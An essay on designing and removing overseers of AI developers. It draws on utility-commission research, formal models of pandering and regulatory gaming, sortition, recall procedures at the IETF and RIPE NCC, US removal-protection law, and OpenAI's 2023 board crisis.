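The drift is easy to find in other industries. Michael Peevey, a former president of the power company Southern California Edison, led California's utility commission for more than a decade. He held secret discussions with Edison about how much its shareholders should pay for the early closure of a nuclear plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023). AI overseers may have similar ties to developers.

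It is much less clear that the public would notice lax oversight of AI. A household sees its power bill every month, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can see whether an overseer read the results of a safety test carefully. Some of the evidence has to stay secret, since a full account of how a model helped plan a cyberattack would also help attackers. Much of the rest is too technical for most voters. Lax oversight can also look like good oversight for years, until somebody misuses a model that should not have been released.

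Voters could still notice some failures, such as an overseer missing meetings, taking a job with the company or holding back a critical report. Elections are therefore more likely to remedy neglect and conflicts of interest than poor technical judgement.

The threat of removal also works only on overseers who want to stay. Someone who plans to join an AI company after one term has little reason to worry about losing a vote. Others may worry so much about it that they choose what looks good to voters over what protects them.

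### Why elected officials pander

Maskin and Tirole (2004) analyse this danger with a simple model in *The Politician and the Judge*. An official makes two successive decisions, each between a popular option and an unpopular one. The popular option is right with probability p, which is more than a half. The official knows which option is right, but shares the public's aims only with probability π and otherwise wants the opposite.

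A "politician" faces an election between the two decisions, while a "judge" stays for both. The public could also make both decisions by referendum. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions out of two, with example values of p = 0.6 and π = 0.7.

| Who decides | Formula | Correct decisions expected |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2p | 1.20 |
| A judge | 2π | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares most about keeping the job | p + π | 1.30 |
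| A politician who cares most about the decision | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.44 |
| A politician whose first decision voters can soon check | 1 + π | 1.70 |

Politicians who care most about staying in office pander, choosing the popular option even when it is wrong. Good and bad officials then behave alike, so voters cannot tell them apart. Politicians who care more about the decision do what they think best, and voters dismiss those who make the unpopular choice, which removes some good officials but a larger share of the bad ones.

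Elections work best when voters are likely to learn before the next election whether an official's first decision was right. Even an official with bad aims then makes the right choice to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole express the condition as δq > 1, where q is the probability that voters learn the truth before the election and δ is the value of staying in office relative to getting one's way on the first decision. If staying in office is worth twice as much as getting one's way, voters must learn the truth more than half the time.

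AI oversight often fails this condition, because it may take years to discover that an overseer approved a dangerous model. Investigation is also expensive, and Maskin and Tirole show that a politician has less reason than a judge to pay for it, since the politician could lose office by acting on an unwelcome finding. An elected AI overseer might therefore prefer to spend money on polling rather than investigation.

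Maskin and Tirole's "The Politician and the Judge" concludes that technical decisions may be best left to officials who don't face re-election, though these officials should have less discretion than elected ones. It also favors such officials where a majority is likely to do great harm to a minority. But it would give the most important decisions to elected officials or to the public itself, because an official who cares deeply about a decision is less likely to pander over it. Releasing a potentially catastrophic AI model is both highly technical and extremely important, so the paper's conclusions support leaving the decision to unelected officials and also support giving it to elected officials or the public.

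They also consider why monitors, such as the US General Accounting Office, are usually unaccountable. They tentatively suggest that an elected monitor would have the same incentive to pander as the officials it was supposed to expose. This is a good reason to protect the people who test AI models from popular pressure, but a weaker one to protect those who decide what to do about the results. In their model, a monitor's reports are useful because voters can respond by dismissing the official, but voters cannot dismiss the head of an AI company.

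The model leaves out campaign donations and assumes that judges have nobody to please, though real appointees often do. Anthropic's trustees, for example, need their colleagues' votes every year, so they could pander to one another.

### Elected and appointed utility regulators

American utility commissions offer a rare chance to compare elected with appointed overseers. Each state has a commission that decides how much private power companies may charge. Governors or legislatures appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten.

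Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why electing regulators might produce different results from having an elected governor appoint them. Voters have only one vote for governor and usually base it on issues such as taxes or schools. A governor can therefore appoint commissioners who favour the power companies, and gain the companies' support, without losing many votes. In a separate election for commissioners, regulation is the only issue. The argument also applies to government AI institutes.

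To test the idea, Besley and Coate compared long-run electricity prices between 1960 and 1997 in states that kept the same method of choosing regulators throughout, allowing for differences in costs, population and economic conditions. Besley (2002), in a summary also called *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, reports that households in states with elected commissioners paid about $60 a year less, in 1992 prices. Those states were also less likely to pass changes in the companies' costs on to customers. A 1984 review had concluded that the method probably made little difference to the average customer, but most of the studies it covered had not followed states over time.

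Cheaper power does not necessarily mean better regulation. Besley also describes suggestive evidence that states with elected commissioners had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, perhaps because low prices discouraged investment in the network. Pandering to voters would produce this pattern, since they see their bills at once but may not feel the effects of a neglected grid for years. An elected AI overseer could likewise favour early access to a useful model over protection against an accident that might happen years later.

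#### How well the finding holds up

States that elect their regulators may differ in other ways that keep prices low. Guerriero (2009), in *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies*, studied 49 states from 1970 to 1997 and found that they were more likely to adopt elections when they had cheaper ways of generating power, and less likely when Republicans made the reform. Prices were still lower under elected regulators after a statistical correction meant to separate the effect of elections from the reasons for adopting them. But Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, made a similar correction and found an effect only for elected judges, who hear appeals against regulators' decisions. The link between elections and lower prices is therefore fairly well established, but it is less certain that elections cause the lower prices.

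In *Do Elected Public Utility Commissioners Behave More Politically than Appointed Ones?*, Quast (2006) studied telephone regulation and found that the party of elected commissioners made a significant difference to the prices companies paid to lease parts of a network, but not to retail prices. For appointed commissioners, party seemed to matter mainly for retail prices. A likely explanation is that elected commissioners of both parties are careful about the prices voters see and follow their own politics on the rest. Most decisions in AI oversight are more like the lease prices, in that voters rarely see them.

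Public attention also varies over time. *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners* finds that Arizona's commissioners set prices more favourable to consumers when inflation rises and when citizens complain more. Elected regulators may need this kind of pressure to keep serving the public.

#### Voters against company money

Recent elections in Georgia show that angry voters can defeat a well-funded candidate. The state's Public Service Commission had approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bills. Voters removed two commissioners in 2025. In November 2026 they elected Shelia Edwards over an opponent who had more than $3 million in support from pro-industry groups, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (2026). Until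 bills rose sharply, however, the commission had worked largely out of public view.

Voters may also blame regulators for things outside their control. Hardy reports in *Voters make governors, regulators answer for high power bills* that state leaders say they can do little to lower costs because of conditions in the wider energy market. Voters could similarly remove an elected AI overseer over job losses that no safety review could have prevented.

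Companies have more influence when few people pay attention. Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?* examined donations to elected commissioners in nine states over a decade. Fossil fuel and power interests supplied about $13.5 million, or 35% of the money given in donations of $250 or more. Commissioners served an average of 7.4 years in states that elect them, and 9.2 years where these interests gave at least 30% of the money. Donors may prefer likely winners, so the figures don't prove that money kept commissioners in office. But a regulator who relies on the industry for campaign funds has a reason to avoid offending it.

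Fundraising was especially unequal in Louisiana's 2026 races, where Republican candidates for two seats had raised $1.26 million by late September and the Democrats less than $40,000, according to Inside Climate News' *How the Blue Wave Hit Utility Commissions*. Republicans won both seats, although one of the winners had refused money from regulated utilities. A campaign for one of the example body's nine seats might need to reach only a few thousand voters, so an AI company could easily outspend ordinary candidates.

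### The case for appointment and co-option

Appointment makes it easier to require expertise. The Rio Grande Foundation (2020), a think tank in New Mexico, complained that the state's elected utility commissioners were too often unqualified, and proposed that the governor appoint them with help from a nominating committee. New Mexico switched to appointment in 2023 and required commissioners to have degrees in fields related to energy. Floodlight reports that the new commissioners granted the main power company only about a quarter of the rate increase it wanted. They also ordered it to return about $115 million in excess profits, and the company appealed that order. One set of appointees can't show that appointment works better in general, but these were clearly willing to confront the industry.

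Expertise is probably even more important in AI oversight. Someone who appoints all nine members of a body can make sure they include specialists in computer security, biology and law, whereas separate elections for each seat might fill the body with lawyers. Appointees can also spend their time on the work instead of campaigning, and they don't need donations.

Co-option also keeps appointments away from politicians, which matters if a government wants lenient oversight, perhaps because it uses the same AI systems for surveillance or war. Sitting overseers know which skills the body lacks and which candidates have a reputation for giving way to companies. They can also protect a colleague whose correct decision has angered the public.

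A company can still influence appointed overseers through the politicians who choose them. In *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, Van Orden (2022) studied the 2005 repeal of a federal law that restricted political donations by power companies. The repeal made donations from company funds legal in 30 states, while state laws still banned them in the other 20. Before the repeal, regulators in the two groups allowed similar returns on shareholders' investment. Afterwards, the allowed return was about 0.45 percentage points higher where companies could donate, and the effect was larger when Van Orden left out states with elected commissioners. Van Orden adds in Utility Dive, an energy news site, that companies gave more and won higher returns where legislatures appointed the regulators than where voters elected them.

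This is good evidence that appointment can shift capture from the regulator to the politician. Appointment may also make capture harder to see, because a private conversation between a company and a governor leaves no campaign record. An energy activist in New Mexico told Floodlight that she preferred elected commissioners because campaign records had exposed the power company's spending, and its favoured candidates had then lost.

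Officials can also use appointments to dilute an elected body. According to Inside Climate News, Alabama voters removed two utility commissioners in the 2026 primaries, but a law passed that April is expanding the commission from three seats to seven, and the outgoing governor is filling new seats.

Under co-option, the pressure is more likely to come from funders. An evaluator's sitting board members know what would put a major donor's next grant at risk, and they can choose cautious colleagues without the donor suggesting a candidate. After several rounds of this, everyone on the board may sincerely believe that confrontation is unwise.

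### Whether a large group judges better

If experts can be captured, a large number of ordinary people might be safer, and perhaps wiser too. The classic argument for their wisdom is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that 101 people vote on whether an overseer has failed, that there is a correct answer, and that each person finds it with probability p independently of the others. The probability that at least 51 of them are right is

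Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Adding voters makes both effects stronger. With 5,001 voters from the example body, a probability of just 51% each makes the majority right about 92% of the time, and 49% each makes it right about 8% of the time.

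The theorem therefore supports a large electorate only if its members do better than a coin toss and make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they all learn about the overseer from the same report. Suppose the report is sound three times in four. When it is sound, each voter is right 65% of the time, and when it is misleading, only 25% of the time. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, but they tend to be wrong together. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right when the report is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time, and even 50,000 voters could not do better.

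When voters rely more heavily on the same bad source, the majority can be right less often than the individual voters. Suppose a report is misleading half the time, and each voter is right 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 55% of the time, but the majority is right only about half the time. In AI oversight, the company often supplies the facts that all voters rely on, so it may be able to mislead thousands of them with a single document.

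### The case for and against sortition

The jury theorem also suggests that a group need not be huge to be accurate. If 101 people studied the evidence, judged independently and were each right 65% of the time, their majority vote would be right in more than 99% of cases. Few of the example body's 50,000 members would study a case that closely, but a panel chosen by lot could be paid to do so.

Supporters of sortition also value how representative it is. Elections favour people with money, connections and a taste for campaigning, while a lottery gives everyone in the pool an equal chance of a seat. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, a lottery should produce a group whose aims match the public's, without giving its members a reason to pander. Members have no campaigns for a company to fund, and the company can't know in advance whom to befriend, although a well-organised bloc may still get some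 seats by chance. The public may also accept an unwelcome decision more readily from people like themselves who have heard both sides.

But members of the public would lack the knowledge that Maskin and Tirole's officials have. Nine people chosen at random would probably include nobody who could find the flaw in a test of an AI model. Experts could brief them, but members who relied on the same experts might all make the same mistake. The organisers would also influence the members through the questions they set and the witnesses they invited. Letting members call their own witnesses would help if they knew enough to see what the organisers had left out.

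The lack of re-election also has drawbacks. Members lose nothing at the end of the term if they never read the papers, and they have to leave even if they do excellent work.

#### Farrell and Han's criticism

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han wrote *AI and Democratic Publics*, the critique of sortition mentioned earlier. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell uses Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* to explain why randomly selected groups lack the authority to act for the public. A group that mirrors the population can show what the public thinks, much as a map shows terrain, but the public never chose it, and it may have disbanded by the time anyone objects to its conclusions.

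Farrell also thinks this makes such groups convenient for AI companies. In its 2023 call for democratic experiments, OpenAI asked how chatbots should treat public figures and disputed views, but not who decides on new releases or who gets the money. Farrell and Han see actual democracy as a struggle between organised groups over these matters of power and resources.

The criticism is strongest against company consultations, whose results the company can ignore. A law could give a randomly selected panel authority over an overseer's job, just as courts give juries authority over verdicts. The panel would still not answer to voters, but an elected legislature could change its powers. Farrell and Han's alternative also has a problem, because the organised groups they want to bring back into the debate are the ones best placed to capture an election that most people ignore.

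### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies would avoid the problem of expertise by giving the assemblies only part of the work. An assembly would decide which values AI policy should serve and how much risk is acceptable. Experts would investigate technical incidents, since investigations must be quick and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. Assemblies would also set the emergency limits and carry out the later reviews described above.

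This division follows Maskin and Tirole's reasoning quite closely. People don't need technical training to say how much danger they would accept in return for better medicine, and no expert has a special claim to answer for them. The division also avoids applying the jury theorem to questions that have no correct answer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Technical judgements often involve choices about values. Suppose an assembly forbids the release of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a major disaster in a year. One expert estimates a particular model's chance at 1 in 20,000, and another, who assumes that attackers are more skilled, puts it at 1 in 2,000. Whoever chooses between the assumptions decides whether the model may be released. The assembly would therefore also have to say how cautious experts should be when the evidence is unclear, and the experts would have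 to report their disagreements instead of a single agreed figure.

Later reviews could also make elections more useful. A panel with access to confidential records could publish a judgement on an overseer's past decisions without revealing dangerous details. This would give members of the example body more reliable information than campaign material when they voted, provided that neither the overseer nor the company had chosen the panel.

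## How can an overseer be removed and replaced?

A report that exposes a bad overseer is useful only if somebody has the power to remove that overseer. The table shows the main ways an overseer can be replaced, with an actual rule or proposal for each.

Two of the examples come from technical organisations whose participants have long chosen their own leaders. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards for the internet, and RIPE NCC registers internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Neither exists to restrain a single powerful company, so their rules have probably faced less pressure than an AI oversight body's would.

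| Way out of office | Who starts it | What they must show | Who decides | Who fills the seat | Who governs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of term (IETF) | Nobody, since the date is fixed | Nothing | A nominating committee, then a confirming body | The same two bodies | The sitting member, until the handover |
| Removal for cause (US Federal Trade Commission until June 2026) | The president | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The president, subject to the courts | The president, with the Senate's consent | The remaining commissioners |
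| Removal at will (the same commission since June 2026) | The president | Nothing | The president | The president, with the Senate's consent | The remaining commissioners |
| Expulsion by colleagues (a 2019 proposal at the IETF) | Fellow members | No fixed grounds | Two thirds of the other members, and a second body on appeal | The nominating committee and a confirming body | The remaining members |
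| Recall by petition and lottery (IETF) | 20 eligible participants | Reasons and evidence | Three quarters of a randomly drawn committee | The nominating committee and a confirming body | The remaining members |
| Recall by a members' vote (RIPE NCC) | Members who call a general meeting | Nothing | Two thirds of the votes cast | A general meeting | The remaining board, if it has at least two members |
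| Removal by a court (California nonprofits) | A director, a group of members or the attorney general | Dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty | A judge | Whoever normally fills it | The remaining directors |

Letting an overseer's term expire causes the least conflict because nobody has to accuse the overseer of anything. Each year the IETF's nominating committee reviews about half the seats on the IETF's main leadership bodies and picks either the current member or someone it thinks would do better. But if a company wins over an overseer in the first month, the wait for the term to end can be long. The end of a term also doesn't always remove the overseer. US Federal Trade Commissioners stay on after their seven-year terms until a successor takes over, so a president or Senate that likes a commissioner can keep them by delaying the replacement.

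### Removal for cause and removal at will

For-cause protection allows an appointer to dismiss an overseer only for reasons listed in advance. The law let the president remove the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Disagreement about policy does not qualify. The same rule would protect an AI overseer who blocked a popular but dangerous model. It would also protect one who approved every model, because leniency is hard to distinguish from an honest difference of judgement.

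Protection of this kind also requires a fair procedure. In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for cause. The Supreme Court found that the administration had not let Cook argue her case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The justices voted five to four to keep her in office while the litigation continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that doing otherwise "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment" (quoted by Ballotpedia). A list of permitted causes gives an overseer little protection if the appointer can state a cause and act on it before anyone checks it.

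Removal at will is much faster, and it helps an appointer who suspects that a company has bought an overseer but cannot prove it. But the appointer can just as easily dismiss an overseer for being strict. To prevent this at OpenAI, Caputo proposed protecting members of the Safety Advisory Group from removal, having the board ratify their appointments, and paying for their work from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. The proposal drew on the examples of the FTC and the Federal Reserve, but only the Federal Reserve still has its protection from removal.

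#### What the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He named none of the legal causes for removal and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ruled in her favour because a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), struck down the protection and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

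The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. In the majority's view, freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more dependent on Congress. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the historical record is much less clear than the majority claimed.

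The majority's chain of accountability would be weak for AI oversight because few people would decide their vote on this issue. Besley and Coate made the same argument about governors who appoint utility regulators.

#### What the decision means for an AI commission

Congress could still create an AI commission, but it probably could not both give the commission strong powers and protect its members from dismissal by the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court treats an agency as exercising executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in federal court. A commission that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly do at least one of these, so the president could dismiss its members at will.

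A commission that only tested models and published the results would have a better case for protection from removal, because the Court accepted that some federal offices may carry no executive power. But it would depend on another agency to act on its findings, and the president could dismiss that agency's leaders. The Federal Reserve's exemption is unlikely to help a new AI agency, because the Court based it on a "distinct historical tradition" going back to the country's early national banks.

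According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate can still refuse to confirm replacements, and Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. Suppose an AI commission had nine members and a quorum of six. A president who dismissed four members could not use the remaining five to approve a friendly company's model. But the commission could not block a dangerous model either, which would benefit a developer that wanted no oversight. A quorum is therefore more useful if companies need the commission's approval before a release than if they may release anything it has not forbidden.

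The decision concerns federal officials, so states can still protect their own regulators from removal as far as their constitutions allow. Companies can also protect internal overseers in their own rules, as Caputo suggested. A private safety board could now have stronger formal protection than a federal commission, although that protection does little if the company can rewrite the rules.

### Expulsion by fellow overseers

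Colleagues are often the first to notice that an overseer has stopped reading the evidence or is behaving badly. *Updated Recall Procedures for IETF Leadership* (Rescorla and StJohns, 2019) therefore proposed that two IETF leadership bodies should be able to expel their own members. Two thirds of the other members would have to agree, or six of the other eight overseers in the example body. The accused could make a statement before the vote and appeal within seven days. A second body would then have a week to confirm the expulsion, also by two thirds, or the expulsion would lapse. After a failed attempt, nobody could try again for six months.

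The proposal was meant for extreme cases, such as serious misconduct or a member who had disappeared, but Rescorla and StJohns acknowledge that a majority could use it to suppress dissent. This danger would be greater in AI oversight. If a developer had won over six of the example body's nine overseers, those six could expel the other three one at a time. The appeal would help only if the second body was independent of the first.

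The proposed secrecy would make such a purge harder to detect. The public would learn of an attempt to expel a member only if it succeeded, and would not learn how many members had voted for it. If the accused resigned first, the body would not reveal that proceedings had taken place. This would spare people embarrassment, but it would also let a majority pressure a colleague into leaving without anyone outside knowing. The IETF's current rules, collected in *BCP 10*, do not include the proposal.

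### The IETF's recall by lottery

The IETF, which has no formal membership list, selects its leaders through a nominating committee drawn by lot rather than a mass election. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, sets out the rules. The committee's ten voting members come from a pool of volunteers, with no more than two from the same employer. The lottery uses random data that nobody knows until the day of the draw, so that others can check the result and nobody can arrange it in advance. The committee chooses one candidate for each open seat, and a separate body accepts or rejects the choice.

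*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) updated the conditions for volunteering. A person now qualifies if they have attended three of the last five meetings, in person or online, have recently chaired a working group or served as its secretary, or have written or edited at least two recent IETF documents.

The recall procedure uses the same pool:

1. At least 20 people who could serve on a nominating committee sign a petition with reasons and evidence. No more than two may share an employer.
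2. The president of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, appoints someone to chair a recall committee. The president may not judge whether the petition has merit.
3. A lottery picks the committee's ten voting members. The accused and the petitioners cannot serve.
4. The committee investigates, consults other people and lets the accused submit a written statement.
5. Three quarters of those who vote must favour removal.
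6. If the recall succeeds, a nominating committee chooses a replacement, normally within six weeks including confirmation. The person removed cannot hold any of these leadership positions for two years.

The lottery prevents the accusers from deciding the case themselves, and the high threshold makes the committee hard to pack. Duke calculates that, ignoring the limit per employer, an attacker facing 300 legitimate volunteers would need 365 of its own for an even chance of winning six of the ten places. That attacker would have about a 10% chance of winning eight places, the number needed for removal if all ten members voted and nobody else did.

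The procedure has proved slow, even in a very clear case. In November 2012 participants petitioned to recall a member of the IETF's administrative committee who had been absent for more than three months and had not resigned. After somebody challenged one signer's eligibility, the organiser added two more names. He then asked people to stop signing, because each signer reduced the pool of people who could serve on the recall committee. St.Amour (2012), then the Internet Society's president, acknowledged the petition and promised to appoint a chair.

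According to Rescorla and StJohns, nobody had completed an IETF recall by 2019, although one petition got fairly far before the member resigned. That was probably the 2012 case. They conclude that the procedure is too hard to start and too slow, so it often seems easier to wait for the next annual selection. The threat of recall may still have pushed the absent member to leave. An AI overseer backed by a company would have more reason to stay and contest the recall.

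### Recall by a members' vote

RIPE NCC's articles of association let its members dismiss a board member directly, at any time, by two thirds of the votes cast at a general meeting. The members don't have to prove misconduct, so they can act on a loss of confidence. They can also suspend a board member for up to three months. Suspension would be especially useful for an AI oversight body, because it would keep an overseer out of sensitive decisions during an investigation without giving the seat to someone else.

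In May 2024 someone on a RIPE NCC mailing list asked how many members it would take to recall the board and force a new election. A reply signed by Rob (2024) said they would first need enough support to call an extraordinary general meeting with resolutions to dismiss the board members, and then two thirds of the votes to pass them.

The articles have different rules for removing and replacing overseers. Candidates need the written support of at least five members and must be nominated three weeks before a meeting. A replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. The board keeps its full authority while at least two people remain on it, but must call a meeting to elect more if it has fewer than three. If the members dismissed everyone, or left only one person in office, nobody would have that authority until the members elected successors. A group that wants to remove a whole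 board therefore needs candidates ready, and so does a company that hopes to exploit the confusion.

### Removal by a court or public authority

If an oversight body has no members who can vote to recall an overseer, as with a nonprofit whose board chooses its own successors, a court may be the only outside authority able to remove a captured overseer. In California, the state attorney general or another director can ask a judge to remove a director of a public-benefit nonprofit for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties. If the nonprofit has members, a small group of them can also sue.

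A court is harder to pack with supporters than a membership, and a judge has to give reasons. But lawsuits are slow, and poor judgement about the safety of a model would seldom amount to gross abuse. The oversight body or the company it oversees may also hold the evidence. Courts are better suited to removing an overseer for theft or bribery than for gradually adopting a company's views.

### Why removal and replacement need separate votes

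When voters can remove and replace an overseer, they decide whether that person should continue and, if not, which candidate should take over. Putting both questions on one ballot saves time, but it can give the seat to someone most voters oppose.

Suppose 5,000 members of the example body vote. On the first question, 2,550 want to remove an overseer and 2,450 want to keep her. She cannot stand on the second question, where the candidate with the most votes wins:

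| Candidate | First preferences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1,750 | 35% |
| Baker | 1,650 | 33% |
| Clark | 1,600 | 32% |

Adams takes the seat with 35% of the vote, although 49% wanted the old overseer to stay. If Clark's supporters all prefer Baker to Adams, Baker would have beaten Adams by 3,250 votes to 1,750 in a direct contest. If a developer controls the 1,750 votes for Adams as a bloc and also uses them to vote for removal, it needs removal votes from only 800 other members who are unhappy with the overseer, and none of them has to support Adams.

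A separate election with a runoff or ranked ballots would prevent this. Members could also vote on the overseer's record without worrying about which candidate would benefit. However, it would require a second campaign and leave the seat empty for a time.

A single vote can safely decide both removal and replacement if the successor also needs a majority. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a new one with the votes of more than half its members. This avoids a vacancy and prevents a candidate with only minority support from winning, but an unpopular leader can stay in office because opponents cannot agree on a successor.

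#### The rejected Polkadot procedure

Token holders in Polkadot, a blockchain network, voted on *Polkadot Community Foundation*, a proposal for a process with separate votes. It concerned a Cayman Islands foundation that carries out the token holders' decisions in the legal world. The foundation had chosen three of its five directors, and the two seats meant for community representatives were vacant.

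Token holders rejected a proposal for electing community directors that included a way to remove them. Any token holder could have proposed a removal, with a detailed justification, and token holders would have voted on it. The other community director would have served alone until another vote filled the vacancy. One group that voted against the proposal saw no rationale for electing directors this way, especially as directors have legal liabilities.

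Even with separate votes, the replacement rule would have been unfair, because candidates would have stood one at a time and the first to win approval would have taken the seat. If 55% of voters found Adams acceptable but 60% preferred Baker, Adams could still win by applying first. A well-prepared bloc could have a candidate ready before a removal vote had finished.

#### Who should start a removal

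The people who choose replacements also need to stay out of decisions to create vacancies. Under the IETF's petition rules, members of the sitting nominating committee appear able to sign a recall petition. The IETF's *Revision of the Recall Initiation Model* calls this a "singularly poor idea", because members could start the removal of someone they hoped to replace. They also see confidential information about leaders, so others might suspect them of misusing it. An AI company that won over a selection committee with both powers could use it to seek an overseer's removal and then choose the replacement.

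### When a new government inherits the overseers' tools

A new government may be able to disable an oversight body it dislikes without abolishing it. It can put its own people in charge and keep the staff, procedures and official seal of approval. The body would still appear to be working, so the public might not notice that it had stopped restraining anyone.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of how this could happen in a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, an earlier government sets up safeguards, and officials then adopt a standard review process that either passes or flags each proposed action. A successor, who may want to weaken democratic limits on power, inherits the process. The successor can redraft an action until it passes and apply what it learns from each attempt elsewhere.

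Peterson's basic formula for the chance that at least one harmful action succeeds in this way is

P = 1 − (1 − ρψ)ᴹᴺ,

where N is the number of places in the system at which the successor can try, M is the number of attempts at each, ρ is the chance that one attempt passes review and could do serious harm, and ψ is the chance that it then stays in force long enough to matter. Suppose ρ is 4%, ψ is 50%, and the successor can make five attempts at each of 20 places. Each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Faster appeals that cut ψ to 25% would reduce this to 63%. Allowing only one attempt at each place, with ψ still at 50%, would reduce it to 33%.

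Clearer rules make open abuse easier to detect, but a successor can also learn from them how to get a bad decision approved. Peterson combines the two risks as 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − P), where F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and P is the chance that a successor gets a bad decision approved. The table gives invented values for an oversight body with increasingly detailed rules.

| Rules | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Hidden abuse succeeds (P) | Either succeeds |
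|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30% | 5% | 34% |
| Clear | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Very detailed | 8% | 20% | 26% |

Replacing vague rules with clear ones makes the body safer because it prevents a lot of open abuse. Adding still more detail prevents little further open abuse and doubles hidden abuse. This reversal depends on extra detail having diminishing benefits, a plausible assumption that the model does not test against real cases.

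Peterson's model is about governments that use AI, so it applies to bodies that regulate AI companies only by analogy. But the analogy is quite close where an oversight body approves AI models against a fixed checklist. Overseers who wanted to help a developer could tell it which tests to repeat, which results to leave out and how to reword its safety case until the AI model passed with every document in order.

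Based on the model, possible safeguards are to limit how often a developer can resubmit a case, separate the people who run the tests from those who want the approval, and give outsiders a quick way to challenge a decision. These would have to be in place before the change of government, since a hostile successor would have no reason to add them. Peterson also finds that a later, well-meaning government may repair only part of the system because so much routine work depends on it by then. New overseers might therefore have to replace the checklist as well as the people who had learned to get around it.

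## What happened when OpenAI's overseers were overruled?

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees and its largest investor, Microsoft, forced out most of the company's nonprofit board, although neither had the legal power to remove its members. The board was supposed to make the company put humanity's interests ahead of profit, if necessary by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman had said that June. When the board fired him, he was back within five days. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord said in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

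### Five days in November

Formally, OpenAI's directors answered only to one another. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, made the directors the nonprofit's only members. Only members could elect or remove a director, and they didn't need a cause. They could act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. If these rules still applied in 2023, any four of the six directors could remove the other two.

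On 17 November four of them dismissed Altman and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board he chaired. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but learned of the decision only about a minute before the public did.

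By the following Monday, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated both men, according to Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Sutskever signed it too. The board at first held firm. A person close to the talks said it was ready to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board gave in late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

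No rule required any of the directors to resign. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the three outside directors were a majority of the four remaining board members, so they could have stayed and refused to reinstate Altman.

### Why the threat to leave worked like a recall

The letter resembled a recall petition. Employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and asked them to resign in favor of a new board, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. But there was no ballot and no neutral body to hear the directors' side. The employees had power because they threatened to leave, and without researchers the board would have had little to oversee.

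Threats to resign are often weak because people who leave alone lose their pay and their employer can replace them. Microsoft made the OpenAI employees' threat much stronger by offering all of them jobs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that within 24 hours of the dismissal the company had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ them, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI also depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, according to *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023). Microsoft had a licence to use the technology as well, so employees could have continued much of their work there.

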